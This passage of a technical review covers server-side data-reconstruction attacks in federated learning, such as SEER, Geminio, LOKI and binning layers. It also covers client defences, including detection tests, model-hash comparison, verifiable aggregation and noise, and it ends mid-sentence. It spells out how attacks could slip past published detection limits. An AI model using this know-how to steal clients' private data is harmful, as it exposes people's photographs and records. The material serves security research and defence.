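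A server could try to stay below the limit by weakening the domination. Garov and colleagues tried this with Fishing on 100 batches of 128 CIFAR-10 photographs, counting an attack as detected if D-SNR exceeded 5 or the filter test flagged it.

| Strength setting of Fishing | Batches with a good reconstruction | Good reconstructions that escaped detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 77 | 4 |
| 100 | 63 | 8 |
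| 50 | 52 | 4 |
| 12.5 | 8 | 1 |

Weakening the attack mostly made it fail. This is better evidence than a test against the original attack alone, because the attacker adapted to the defence, although only by changing one setting.

Some models that nobody has tampered with also score high, for example when they have overfitted their training data. Garov and colleagues don't regard these as false alarms, because a single example dominates the update. A passive server could reconstruct that example, so the client has good reason to skip the round.

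D-SNR misses attacks that separate many examples at once. Wang and Li tried it on an attack that inserts a layer to sort inputs into bins, and the scores stayed close to zero because no single example dominated. D-SNR is therefore useful only alongside other tests, such as inspecting the architecture or the weights, where the inserted layer is obvious.

### SEER, an attack designed to pass

Having shown that they could detect the earlier attacks, Garov and colleagues built one that they could not. In SEER, the server trains three things together: the model it sends out, a secret linear map $d$ that it applies to the update, and a secret reconstructor $r$ that turns the result into an image. It also picks a property that usually singles out one example, such as being the brightest image in the batch. Training minimises

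$$\lVert r(d(g_{\text{target}})) - x_{\text{target}} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \neq \text{target}} \lVert d(g_i) \rVert^2$$

where $x_{\text{target}}$ is the image with the property, $g_i$ is the gradient from example $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two aims. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second pushes the other examples' gradients to zero after the secret map, though not before it.

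Suppose a model has only two parameters and three photographs produce the gradients (4, 4), (3, 3) and (5, 1). Their lengths are 5.7, 4.2 and 5.1, so D-SNR is about 0.6 and nothing looks wrong. The client sends the sum, (12, 8). The server's secret map subtracts the second number from the first and gets 4. The first two gradients each give 0 under this map, so the 4 comes from the third photograph alone. The client can't repeat the calculation because it doesn't know the map.

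Using brightness as the property, SEER gave good reconstructions from 94% of batches of 128 CIFAR-10 photographs. It still worked with batches of 512, and it recovered an image from 82% of batches of 64 ImageNet photographs, which are larger. When the server saw only the sum of four or eight clients' updates, the success rate was between 41% and 61%. The server needs sample data to train the attack, but 2,500 images were enough for a success rate of 81%.

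In the comparison with Fishing, SEER succeeded on 90 of 100 batches, and neither D-SNR nor the filter test detected any of those 90. SEER also doesn't require the server to send different models to different clients, so comparing hashes wouldn't stop it. Garov and colleagues saw no clear way to detect it at the time, but they thought better client-side tests were the most promising defence.

### Whether SEER would work in practice

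Wang and Li reply that SEER depends on batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales each example's values using the average and spread over the whole batch. This lets the network respond to the brightest image in a batch, whatever its absolute brightness. Without such layers, a network processes each image independently, so the server has to fix a brightness limit in advance. The best it can do is choose a limit that each image exceeds with probability $1/B$, where $B$ is the batch size. The chance that exactly one image exceeds it is

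$$B \cdot \frac{1}{B}\left(1 - \frac{1}{B}\right)^{B-1} \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 37\%$$

for large batches, compared with over 90% when the network has batch normalisation. Wang and Li add that many modern networks use other kinds of normalisation, and that batch normalisation suits federated learning badly because clients with different data compute different averages.

They conclude that SEER is ineffective against most current networks. Their calculation doesn't support so strong a claim, because a server that singles out one image in 37% of attempts can try again in a later round. They also report no experiment with SEER on a network without batch normalisation, so its actual success rate there could be close to 37% or well below it.

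They also object that under FedAvg, a client that takes many training steps before replying gradually overwrites the crafted parameters. In tests by Garov and colleagues, SEER's success rate fell from 94% to 6% after five ordinary rounds of training the model. The server used the same decoder throughout, and Garov and colleagues expect that retraining it each round would help the attack.

However, the server often sets the learning rate, which determines how far each step moves the parameters. Shan and colleagues used this in their attack, because with a very small learning rate, such as one in a million, the crafted parameters barely change during local training. They recovered a recognisable picture of a safe from a client that had trained for 32 steps on 256 photographs in batches of 8. Clients that rely on FedAvg for protection should therefore also reject implausibly small learning rates.

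### Watching the first few training steps

Wang and Li also propose a test of their own, although they doubt that realistic systems need it. The client takes five trial steps on 128 of its examples before the real training. After each step it records the mean, the standard deviation and the largest absolute value of the parameters in the layers that attackers usually alter. These are the first and last fully connected layers, the first convolutional layer and, in transformers, the first and last attention layers. For up to three batch normalisation layers, it records the same statistics of their outputs, with attacks like SEER in mind. It then computes how unusual each new value is:

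$$Z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the new value, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the earlier ones. If a layer's mean bias was 0.10, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.10 and then jumps to 0.17, $Z$ is about 10. The client rejects the model if any score exceeds a limit.

This test doesn't require a model from an earlier round, so a phone can use it the first time it takes part. But the published evidence is thin. Wang and Li measured the scores for only one attack, Fishing, which D-SNR already detects, and they give no detection or false-alarm rates. After one trial step on a ResNet18 crafted with Fishing, the score for the mean bias in the last layer was about 97 billion, but the score for the spread of that layer's weights was only 2,160. That second score wouldn't stand out, because the highest scores of a ResNet18 that hadn't been tampered with rose to nearly 4,000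 during ordinary training.

Scores this high in an honest model probably arise because $\sigma$ is computed from a few nearly identical values, so it is very small and dividing by it gives even a harmless change a high score. A usable limit would have to tolerate such scores and still catch subtler attacks.

### Structure in the weights

Carletti and colleagues tested four attacks whose designers had presented them as hard to detect: SEER, Geminio, and two in which the server sets parameters using a formula.

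The first is in *Scale-MIA* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The server gives every neuron in a fully connected layer the same weights but a different bias, which sorts the layer's inputs into bins. It uses the sum of the clients' updates to work out those inputs. The earlier layers have already turned each image into a list of features, so the server also trains a decoder to turn the features back into images.

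The second attack, from *Maximum Knowledge Orthogonality Reconstruction with Gradients in Federated Learning* (2023), arranges neurons in pairs. Each neuron's weights and bias are a negative multiple of its partner's, so the two receive inputs of opposite sign and at most one can respond. The server then knows how signals flow through the network and can solve for the features. The attack pairs convolutional filters in a similar way to preserve details of the image. It also shuffles the neurons and varies the size of the weights to make the changes less conspicuous.

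Both attacks leave neurons that are copies or multiples of one another. In ordinary training, neurons start from different random weights and learn different things. Carletti and colleagues therefore examine each fully connected layer, with $n$ neurons and $d$ inputs, in four ways:

- They average the distance between the weights of every two neurons. A value below 0.001 means that the neurons are practically identical.
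- They divide the rank of the weight matrix, which counts how many neurons are not combinations of the others, by its highest possible value, the smaller of $n$ and $d$. A result below 0.8 is suspicious.
- They sort the weights into ranges of values and compute the entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of weights in range $k$. The limit is 3 bits, which is what eight equally common ranges would give.
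- They check whether the biases are in perfect order or evenly spaced.

One suspicious result is enough to reject the model. These limits are the standard setting. There is also a more cautious setting and a more sensitive one.

In the attack by Shi and colleagues, the distance is zero and the rank is one. Pairing leaves at most half of the neurons independent, so the rank result is at most 0.5 in a layer with at least as many inputs as neurons. Shuffling the neurons or rescaling their weights doesn't change this limit.

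The bias check can raise false alarms on layers with few neurons. Ten biases fall into increasing order by chance about once in 3.6 million cases, but two do so half the time, and two biases are always evenly spaced because there is only one gap between them. A hospital network training a yes-or-no classifier with two output neurons would have to exempt its output layer. The check would also have to exempt a new model whose biases all start at zero.

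### Comparing the model with an earlier one

Weight tests don't suit SEER or Geminio, because the server trains their parameters and they have no such regular structure. Geminio lets the server describe in words what it wants to steal, for example "any weapon?". A vision-language model scores how well each image in a public collection matches the request. The server then trains the crafted model to make small errors on images that don't match and large errors on those that do. An image's gradient grows with its error, so matching images dominate the client's update, and the server can recover them with existing reconstruction methods.

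Shan and colleagues tested this on batches of 256 small photographs. On average, the attack exposed 65% of the images that matched the request, and 66% of the exposed images were matches. Preparing a crafted model for a new request took less than eight minutes.

Carletti and colleagues noticed that both attacks change how well the model performs on the client's data. In one of their simulations, a client's accuracy collapsed in round 150, when the server replaced the honest model with a crafted one. Their behaviour tests therefore compare the received model with the one the client trained the last time it took part. The client runs both models on all its examples and makes four checks on the errors. In the standard setting, a check raises a flag if:

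- the largest error is above 10 and more than 10 times the old maximum
- more than 10% of the examples have errors over three standard deviations above the old average
- the 95th percentile of the errors has more than tripled
- the standard deviation divided by the mean is more than 1.5 times its old value.

Two flags are enough to reject the model. This is aimed mainly at Geminio, which needs large errors on the images it wants.

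A second set of checks looks for the unusually small gradients that SEER produces. The client measures the length of each example's gradient under both models. It raises one flag if the average has fallen by more than half, another if the standard deviation has fallen by more than a fifth, and a third if the average is below a tenth of its old value. The client again rejects the model if it raises at least two flags. An average below a tenth of its old value raises two flags by itself, so these checks should also protect against gradient suppression, including when the silenced clients' gradients are tiny but not exactly zero.

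Garov and colleagues doubted that clients could detect SEER by tracking the model's error during training, because one client's error is noisy and the attack needs only one round. Carletti and colleagues avoid some of the noise by running both models on the same examples.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Carletti and colleagues ran all the tests together in simulated federations of 10 and 100 clients. The server behaved honestly except in certain rounds, when it sent crafted models to some clients. The data was spread unevenly, so some clients had many examples of one class and few of another. They ran each of the 22 combinations of attack, dataset and federation size ten times.

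The tests detected every attack. The false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest rounds in which a client wrongly rejected the model, varied more:

| Attack | Network | Datasets | False alarms with 10 clients | False alarms with 100 clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shi and colleagues | ResNet18 or a small network | CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, Tiny-ImageNet | 0–33.9% | 0–0.1% |
| Paired weights | LeNet5 | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 0–0.1% | 0–0.2% |
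| SEER | ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | 0–7.3% | 0.1–0.9% |
| Geminio | ResNet34 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | 0% | 0% |

A false-alarm rate of 33.9% would be unacceptable, since a hospital would sit out 68 of 200 honest rounds. The cautious setting lowered the rate to 4.1%, or about eight rounds, and the tests still detected nearly every attack.

Most of the false alarms in the two worst cases came from the checks on errors. One likely reason is that the client's old model was just trained on the client's own data and fits it closely, while the new model is an average of all the clients' models, so the error on the client's data can rise even when the server is honest. For example, a rise in the 95th percentile of the error from 0.02 to 0.08 raises a flag because the value has quadrupled, although it is still tiny. The check on the largest error avoids this problem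 by also requiring an error above 10, and the other checks could use similar minimums.

Uneven data should make false alarms more common, but it doesn't fully explain them. Carletti and colleagues also ran a smaller set of experiments with SEER and Geminio in which they spread the data evenly, and most false-alarm rates were close to zero. But the rate for the Geminio setup with Tiny-ImageNet and 10 clients was 22.8%, compared with zero for uneven data. A federation would have to measure the rate for its own model and data before choosing limits.

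Even a low false-alarm rate matters if attacks are rare. Suppose the server attacks one in every 100,000 clients that it sends a model to, and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%. Clients will then see about 100 false alarms for every real attack. A client loses little by skipping a round after each alarm, but if the app warned the device's owner every time, the owner would soon ignore the warnings.

### Phones without an earlier model

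The behaviour tests are weakest for phones that take part only once. Shan and colleagues had already raised this objection to comparing models over time, because the server chooses the participants and can target clients that have no earlier model.

Carletti and colleagues suggest that such a client compare the received model with a randomly initialised one or with a standard public model. This makes sense in the first round, when an honest server would send a model of that kind. It makes less sense in round 150, because an honest model is then well trained and may have much smaller gradients than a random one, and the client treats smaller gradients as evidence of SEER.

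The experiments in which 30% of the clients took part in each round did include clients without an earlier model. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest round, was between 0.989 and 0.999 for SEER and Geminio. But each client took part in about 30 of the 100 simulated rounds and lacked an earlier model only the first time, so even frequent false alarms among first-time clients would hardly affect the overall AUC.

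The simulated clients also waited only about three rounds between turns. If a server picks ten thousand phones out of ten million each round, a phone waits 1,000 rounds on average, and its old model may be a poor basis for judging the current one.

New phones can still use the weight tests, the filter test, D-SNR and the trial steps of Wang and Li, none of which needs an earlier model. Together these can detect Fishing and the attacks that set parameters by formula. D-SNR and the filter test don't detect SEER, and nobody has reported whether the trial steps do. A public log could help if the server published whole models and not just their hashes, because a new phone could then download a recent model for comparison.

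### Attackers who know the tests

Carletti and colleagues used the original code and settings for all four attacks, none of which was designed to evade their tests. The detection rate of 100% therefore shows that the tests work against attackers who don't know about them. They acknowledge that future attackers will have to keep the crafted model's behaviour consistent with earlier rounds. A server could try to do this by adding a penalty to its training objective when the crafted model's errors or gradients differ too much from the honest model's.

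Shan and colleagues had already described a version of Geminio that suppresses the large errors, although they give no figures for how well this version steals data. The published limits would still allow some attacks of this kind. Suppose a client has 64 images, and its old model's errors average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The server sends a model with an error of 9 on the one image it is targeting and 0.01 on each of the others.

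The largest error is below 10, only one image in 64 stands out, and the 95th percentile has fallen, so none of these checks raises a flag. The standard deviation divided by the mean has risen sharply, which raises one. If gradients are proportional to errors, their average length has fallen by 70%, which also raises a flag. The other gradient checks raise none, because the average length is still above a tenth of its old value and the standard deviation has risen. The model passes both sets of checks because each set raises only one flag.

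However, D-SNR would detect it. The wanted image has a gradient of length 9 and the others add up to 0.63, so the ratio is about 14, above the limit of 5. SEER passes D-SNR but fails the checks for small gradients. Clients are therefore better off running D-SNR alongside the newer checks. An attacker would then have to pass all of them at once, and no published experiment shows whether that is possible without ruining the reconstruction.

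The weight tests look easier to evade. Suppose the server copies one neuron's weights throughout a layer with 512 inputs, then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 to every weight. The average distance between neurons becomes

$$\sqrt{2 \times 512} \times 0.0001 = 0.0032$$

which is above the standard limit of 0.001, and the matrix now has full rank. Shuffling the neurons removes the order of the biases, and the server can choose weights varied enough to pass the entropy test. The noise might also make the reconstruction worse, and the behaviour tests might still detect the attack, but Carletti and colleagues didn't test such a variant.

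They also published before several new attacks appeared. *ARES* (2026) recovers data from large batches without changing the architecture. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi describe active versions of their peeling attack, two of which manipulate only the biases. Three of the four weight tests don't check biases, and the fourth checks only whether they are perfectly ordered or evenly spaced. *No More Guessing* describes an attack that needs no sample data, only the range of values the inputs can take.

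In the procedure of Carletti and colleagues, a client stops training and notifies the server when a weight test fails. This is sensible if the model was damaged by accident, but the notification lets a dishonest server see which attempts failed and adjust the next one.

Even a silent refusal can reveal private information, because the results of the behaviour tests depend on the client's data. If a crafted model fails the test only on phones that hold a picture of a weapon, the server can learn which phones hold such a picture by seeing which ones drop out. The weight tests avoid this problem because every client gets the same result for the same model.

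## Does an identical model for everyone stop data theft?

Secure aggregation obscures a client's update by adding it to a large sum, and it hides which client any data recovered from that sum came from. Model inconsistency defeats both protections, and comparing model hashes restores them. Pasquini and colleagues recommend this comparison but acknowledge that the server can still send everyone the same malicious model, in which case all the hashes match. The four views differ mainly on how well being in a large group protects clients when they are all training a model that the server designed to leak their data.

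### A layer that sorts examples into bins

If only one image activated a neuron, the server can recover that private image by dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) describes a layer designed to isolate images for this purpose. Its neurons all measure the same quantity, such as the image's average brightness, but each responds only above a different threshold.

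Suppose four photographs have brightness 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and three neurons have thresholds 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The neuron at 0.3 responds to the three brightest photographs and the neuron at 0.6 to the two brightest. If the server subtracts the second neuron's gradient from the first's, only the photograph with brightness 0.5 remains. In general,

$$x = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial w_i - \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial w_{i+1}}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial b_i - \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial b_{i+1}}$$

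where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and bias of neuron $i$. This gives the image $x$ exactly if no other image has a brightness between the thresholds of neurons $i$ and $i+1$. That range is a bin. The photographs at 0.7 and 0.8 share a bin, so the server gets only a blend of them. The subtraction also requires each image to affect both neurons equally, which the server arranges by giving them the same connections to the next layer.

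The server chooses the thresholds so that an image is equally likely to fall into any bin. To do this, it needs to know roughly how brightness varies among the clients' images, and Fowl and colleagues got a close estimate from 0.1% of ImageNet. With 128 bins in front of a ResNet18, they recovered 42 of 64 photographs well enough to identify them. With 512 bins, they also recovered 110 of 128 short passages of text word for word.

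Clients would notice an added layer, but some models already contain a suitable one, and in those the server only has to change the layer's parameters. It can let the layer train normally for many rounds, then attack at any time by sending crafted values.

### How much a crowd dilutes the attack

If everyone receives the same binning layer, secure aggregation adds up the gradients from all the clients' examples, and they all compete for the same bins. With $k$ equally likely bins and $N$ examples in the whole cohort, a given example is alone in its bin with probability

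$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{N-1}$$

For 1,000 bins and 64 examples this is about 0.94, so the server recovers about 60 of them. With 100 clients of 64 examples each, it is about 0.0017, or roughly 11 examples out of 6,400. The calculation assumes that the examples fall into bins independently and that each client computes a single gradient. (Fowl and colleagues' own formula gives lower figures because it treats every pattern of bin counts as equally likely. For their test with 128 bins it predicts 45%, while independent draws predict 61%, which is closer to the 42 out of 64 that they identified.)

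The server can compensate by adding bins, but each one makes the layer larger. For 32 by 32 colour images, each bin needs 6,144 weights, including those that convert the layer's output back to the size of an image for the rest of the network.

| Bins | Added weights | Examples recovered out of 6,400 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 6 million | about 11 |
| 6,400 | 39 million | about 2,350 |
| 25,600 | 157 million | about 4,980 |
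| 100,000 | 614 million | about 6,000 |

The language models that Google trains for its keyboard have at most 10 million parameters, so a sudden increase of 157 million would be a good reason for a phone to reject the model.

However, equally likely bins are a poor choice for a server with a large cohort. The server can instead make 999 bins so narrow that each contains, on average, one of the 6,400 examples, and let the last bin take the rest. Each narrow bin then has about a 37% chance of containing exactly one example, so the server recovers about 370 examples instead of 11, or between three and four photographs per client, without adding any weights. This is about the most it can expect, because no choice of widths yields more than about 0.37 examples per bin in a large cohort. A server that also subtracts the examples it has already recovered, as in the peeling attack, might exceed this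 limit.

Fowl and colleagues tested the extreme case of a single narrow bin and recovered one ImageNet photograph from the combined gradient of 16,384 photographs. The recovered photograph showed a minibus with a readable number plate, which they blanked out before publishing. A server using a very small layer can therefore expect to steal somebody's example every few rounds, however large the cohort is.

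An identical model does stop the server from choosing whose data it steals. The server gets a random sample of the cohort's data with no names attached, although the content may identify the owner, as the number plate could. This protection also depends on the other clients being genuine. If the server controls 99 of the 100 clients, it can make them contribute zeros, and the remaining client's 64 examples are again alone with probability 0.94.

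### Giving every client its own place in the sum

A server that can send clients different models can avoid the dilution altogether. *LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) puts a convolutional layer in front of the binning layer. Copying a colour image to the next layer takes three kernels (small filters), one each for red, green and blue. The server sends client 1 a model in which kernels 1 to 3 copy the image and all the others output zero. Client 2's model uses kernels 4 to 6 instead, and so on.

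The binning layer has separate weights for each kernel's output. Client 1's images therefore produce gradients only at the weights behind kernels 1 to 3, and client 2's only at those behind kernels 4 to 6. Secure aggregation adds the updates position by position, so different clients' images never mix. The server needs only enough bins for one client's examples, however many clients take part. It can also tell which client an image came from by its position in the sum.

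Each neuron still has only one bias, so the bias gradients of all the clients mix, and the server can't divide by them. But the division only sets the overall brightness of the image. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the server rescales each result until its brightest pixel is 1. A dark photograph comes out slightly too bright but otherwise intact.

Zhao and colleagues also made the attack work under FedAvg. Fowl and colleagues had a FedAvg version in which each neuron responds only to images inside its own bin, but it needs larger weights as the bins get narrower. In a layer big enough for many clients, the weights become so large that rounding erases the tiny changes from training that are needed to recover the images. When Zhao and colleagues tested this version, the share of images it recovered fell to 7.6% with 15 clients and to below 1% with 30. They solved this by having the kernels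 amplify the image, for example 100 times, and dividing the weights behind them by the same factor. The layer responds as before, but its weights are small enough for the changes to register.

The amplification also makes the first image to land in a bin change the neuron's weights so much that images in later steps no longer activate it. The server therefore gets a clean copy of that image instead of a blend.

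In a test with 100 clients, each holding 64 images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, LOKI recovered 5,290 of the 6,400 images from one round, using a binning layer of only 256 neurons. The best earlier combination of methods recovered 50 images.

A hash comparison would expose this attack because each client receives different kernels, and masks tied to the model wouldn't cancel for the same reason. But Zhao and colleagues also ran LOKI with the same model for every client, and it recovered only slightly fewer images in tests with up to 500 clients. In this version, the server can no longer tell which client each image came from, and it needs a binning layer large enough for the whole cohort. For a cohort of 100, the shared model needs about twice as many added weights as separate kernels to reach the same success rate. The extra size is a real obstacle to attacking a phone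 with little memory, but not much of one for a hospital with a large server.

A hash comparison doesn't stop SEER either, though summing over several clients' updates makes it less successful.

### The same model round after round

The server doesn't need a crafted model if it can collect enough different sums. Suppose it sends the honest model to clients 1 and 2 in one round, to clients 2 and 3 in the next, and to clients 1 and 3 in a third, without changing it. If their updates are still 5, 8 and 4, the sums are 13, 12 and 9. The server can then calculate

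$$\frac{12 + 9 - 13}{2} = 4$$

which is client 3's update. Every client in each round received the same model, so the hashes match every time.

*Securing Secure Aggregation* (Güler and colleagues, 2021) shows that the server can separate the clients' updates without choosing these groups. If it draws a fixed fraction of the clients at random in each round and their updates stay the same, it can almost certainly separate every client's update after about as many rounds as there are clients. Random selection protects clients from a cohort full of colluders, but it doesn't prevent this.

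In *Gradient Disaggregation*, Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021) went further and separated the updates without knowing who took part in which round. They assumed that the server knows only how often each device trained in every block of ten rounds, the kind of figure operators collect to check that training doesn't drain batteries. They put the summed updates into a table with one row per round. As long as each client's update doesn't change between rounds, its attendance record, a list of ones and zeros, must be a weighted combination of the table's columns. Very few lists with the right number of ones meet this condition, so standard optimisation software can usually find the correct one. In simulations with random numbers as updates, this worked for 1,024 clients after 2,048 rounds.

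Real updates change between rounds even if the model doesn't, because clients train on their data in random order. Lam and colleagues treat these changes as noise and recover each client's average update. In tests with 100 clients, 200 rounds and about ten clients per round, they reconstructed exactly which clients took part in each round in most FedAvg settings.

Pasquini and colleagues object that the attack needs clients to return many times with the same data, while a phone in a large deployment probably takes part only once. That makes the attack mainly a danger to small federations, such as groups of hospitals. A hospital could keep the previous model and refuse to train on it again. The hospital would have to compare parameters rather than hashes, because the server can change one unimportant parameter to get a new hash.

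But refusing a repeated model isn't always enough. Lam and colleagues also tested the attack while the server trained the model normally. With a small learning rate and only a few passes over each client's data, the updates changed so slowly that the attack often still worked. With a learning rate ten times higher, it usually failed. Updates also change more slowly towards the end of training, as So and colleagues point out.

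Their remedy is to restrict which cohorts can occur. If clients 1 and 2 always take part together, the server can learn their sum of 13 but never their separate values, 5 and 8. The general rule is that no combination of cohort sums may isolate fewer than $T$ clients. Larger values of $T$ give more privacy but leave fewer permitted cohorts, so fewer clients take part per round on average and training takes longer. The rule also conflicts with a lottery like Lotto, in which each client draws independently of the others.

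### A canary for the whole cohort

The server can also send the canary to every client. The sum at the canary's two parameters then shows whether any client in the cohort has the chosen photograph, but not which one. Pasquini and colleagues count this as partial privacy.

The answer is also less reliable in a large cohort. If one unrelated image in 10,000 sets off the canary by mistake, a batch of 128 images gives a false alarm about 1% of the time, but a cohort with 6,400 images gives one 47% of the time.

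With a more selective canary, though, the server could find the photograph's owner by repeating the test over several rounds, even if all the clients held identical models in each round. Suppose only one of 1,000 clients has the photograph, and half of the clients take part in each round. If the test detects the photograph, the server rules out every client that was absent, and if it doesn't, every client that was present. Each round eliminates about half of the remaining candidates, so after 15 rounds probably only the owner is left. This assumes that the test gives no false alarms and that the owner trains on the photograph whenever it takes part.

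### Checking where the new model came from

The main defense is for clients to check more than whether their models are identical. In honest training, the server computes each model from the previous one and the clients' updates, using the formula for a training step. If clients know the old model and the correct sum of the updates, they can calculate the new model themselves. The server then cannot insert a binning layer or a canary between rounds.

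This requires proof that the server reported the correct sum, although nobody may see the individual updates. Methods that provide such proof go by the name of verifiable aggregation. A well-known one, VeriFL, uses a linearly homomorphic hash, a fingerprint that people can combine in the same way as the values behind it. For an update with $d$ entries, it can take the form

$$H(x) = g_1^{x_1} g_2^{x_2} \cdots g_d^{x_d}$$

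where $g_1$ to $g_d$ are public numbers and the arithmetic takes place in a group where recovering the exponents is infeasible. Multiplying the hashes of several updates gives the hash of their sum.

In the three-client example, with $g = 2$ and numbers small enough to avoid wrapping round, the clients publish $2^5 = 32$, $2^8 = 256$ and $2^4 = 16$. The product is 131,072, which is $2^{17}$, so the total must be 17. If the server claims 18, everyone can see that $2^{18}$ does not equal the product. The clients have to commit to their hashes before they see the total. Otherwise a colluding client could wait for the false total and then publish a hash that makes the product match it.

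In 2022 one of VeriFL's designers, with help from Jinhyun So, found a flaw in its security proof. *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"* (Guo, 2022) explains that the published hashes can help an adversary guess an update that has only a few possible values. Someone who knows that client 3's update lies between 0 and 99 can compute all 100 hashes and see that only an update of 4 gives the published hash, 16. A real update has far too many possible values for this, unless the adversary has a short list of candidates. For example, a server that guesses exactly which examples a client trained on could compute the resulting update and check whether its hash matches.

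The repaired protocol hashes the masked updates instead:

1. Each client commits to the secrets behind its masks.
2. It sends its masked update, along with a signed hash of that masked update.
3. The server publishes the sum of the masked updates and forwards the hashes, so that clients can verify the sum.
4. The clients reveal enough to remove the masks that remain in the sum, and check what they reveal against the commitments.

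Client 3 now publishes the hash of 85, its update with all its masks applied. Guessing the update no longer works because any update could have led to 85. The protocol is secure as long as the number of colluding clients stays below both $t$ and $2t - n$. With 100 clients and a threshold of 67, that allows 33 colluders, the same number as with the signed list of survivors.

VeriFL can save work by verifying the sums of several rounds together. This is reasonable if clients mainly want to know that the final model is correct. But the check comes too late to protect privacy, because clients may already have trained on a crafted model by the time it fails. To protect their data, they would have to verify each sum before training on the model built from it.

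In *SealAgg* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), each client hides check values in its update before encrypting it. Three servers add up the check values along with the rest of the updates and use the totals to detect tampering. Clients can disconnect as soon as they have uploaded, which suits phones, but they rely on the servers to do the checking and don't verify anything themselves.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes an aggregator that compares the direction of each update with that of the total, excludes the updates that differ too much, and averages the rest. The aggregator then publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it followed these rules, without revealing the updates or which ones it excluded. At the scale tested, producing and verifying the proofs took minutes. The proofs would stop the aggregator from quietly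 dropping a hospital's contribution. But the aggregator can read every update it receives, and the proofs don't prevent it from using them to reconstruct the hospital's data.

### When a correct sum doesn't help

Verifying the sum is pointless if the server alone applies it to the model, as Pasquini and colleagues note in passing. Even if the clients know the sum is correct, the server can still send out any model in the next round. Clients have to compute the new model themselves or check the server's model against their own calculation. A phone that last took part 1,000 rounds ago can't do either because it doesn't have the previous model. It would have to download and replay every round since then, or rely on others who followed the training, for example through signatures in a public log.

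The server can also put the binning layer into the first model. Clients then have no earlier model to compare it with, and the server can read their examples from the first sum, even if it carries out every later step correctly. Clients can prevent this by starting from a well-known public model, or by generating the initial parameters from a random number that the server couldn't influence.

Colluding clients can also produce a crafted model even when the sum is correct. Suppose a parameter is 0.2, the server wants it to be 5, and 100 clients take part with a step size of 1. The average update has to be −4.8, so a single colluder submits −480. If the honest updates add up to 2, the parameter becomes 4.98, and everyone can verify that this follows from the true sum. Guo says that the repaired VeriFL doesn't prevent attacks through the inputs of corrupt clients. Clients would need to prove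 that their updates stay within a limit, and the limit would have to be tight, because several colluders can split a large update among themselves. The exclusion rule of Lesaignoux and colleagues addresses the same problem, but it requires showing the aggregator every update.

Nor, as Guo acknowledges, does verifying the sum help a client whose partners all work for the server.

### Noise as a backstop

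Clients can add noise to their own updates, which, unlike all these checks, doesn't depend on recognising an attack. If each client also limits the size of its update, differential privacy bounds what the server can learn about any one person, whatever model it sent. Without that limit, the server can craft a model that produces gradients so large that the noise no longer hides them.

The difficulty is the amount. Zhao and colleagues added random noise to one client's update and increased it until LOKI recovered nothing, which took a standard deviation of 5. They expect this much noise to ruin the model's accuracy. In a large cohort each client can add less, since the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of clients:

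$$0.05 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 5$$

So 10,000 clients could each add one hundredth as much noise. But if the other 9,999 collude and leave out their share, only client 3's own noise of 0.05 protects it. A client that wants protection even then has to add the full amount itself in every round, because it doesn't know when the server will attack.

The server can also average the noise away over repeated rounds, so a client has to stop taking part once it has used up its privacy budget. Noise that hides one person's contribution isn't meant to hide what many people have in common, so a canary sent to everyone would still reveal, for example, that half the cohort has a certain picture.

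### Which checks stop which attacks

In the table below, "caught" means the attack fails or an honest client notices it in time, and "weakened" means the server gets less data or can't tell whose it is. Most entries are inferences from how the attacks and checks work, because nobody has tested all the combinations. The identical-model column assumes a cohort with many honest clients. The last column assumes that clients verify every step from a trustworthy starting model and that colluders can't submit oversized updates. Noise has no column because it weakens every attack listed and catches none.

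| Attack | Identical model for everyone | Randomly drawn cohort | Tests on the device | Verified origin of the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient suppression | Caught | Missed | Caught by the silenced clients | Caught |
| Canary for one client | Caught | Missed | Probably missed | Caught |
| LOKI with separate kernels | Caught | Missed | Caught if the kernels are in the first layer | Caught |
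| Binning layer for everyone | Weakened | Missed | Caught unless disguised | Caught |
| SEER for everyone | Weakened | Missed | Caught if the client has an earlier model | Caught |
| Canary for everyone | Weakened | Missed | Probably missed | Caught |
| Same model over many rounds | Missed | Missed | Missed | Weakened, since updates may barely change in honest training |
| Only one honest client in the cohort | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
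| Passive study of honest updates | Missed | Missed | Weakened by D-SNR | Missed |

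## Whom a client must still trust

A client can't observe the other clients or the server, so each of its checks relies on someone else. Signed hashes rely on whoever vouches for the other clients' keys. A public log relies on its operator and witnesses, and attestation relies on the company that made the processor. Even a test on the device relies on whoever wrote the program that runs it. A check helps only if the party it relies on is less likely to cheat than the server, or is hard for the server to recruit into cheating.

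### The key directory

Signed hashes, model-dependent masks and Lotto's lottery can all fail together if the server's operator can register fake clients. These clients sign whatever hash client 3 holds, give the server the masks they share with client 3, and enter the lottery with valid keys.

In Lotto, clients reach the directory without going through the server, so the server can't substitute its own key for client 1's. It can still register a client 4 that it made up. Jiang and colleagues argue that an attacker couldn't afford to register millions of identities, because running a large network of hijacked devices is expensive and directories usually require a unique identifier that they can verify. Hongkong Post, for example, requires a personal identity document for its digital certificates.

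Smaller federations need far fewer than that. In the earlier example with 200 places and a minimum population of 200,000, each client wins with probability 0.0013. The false-dropout attack needs 68 colluders in the cohort, so the server needs about

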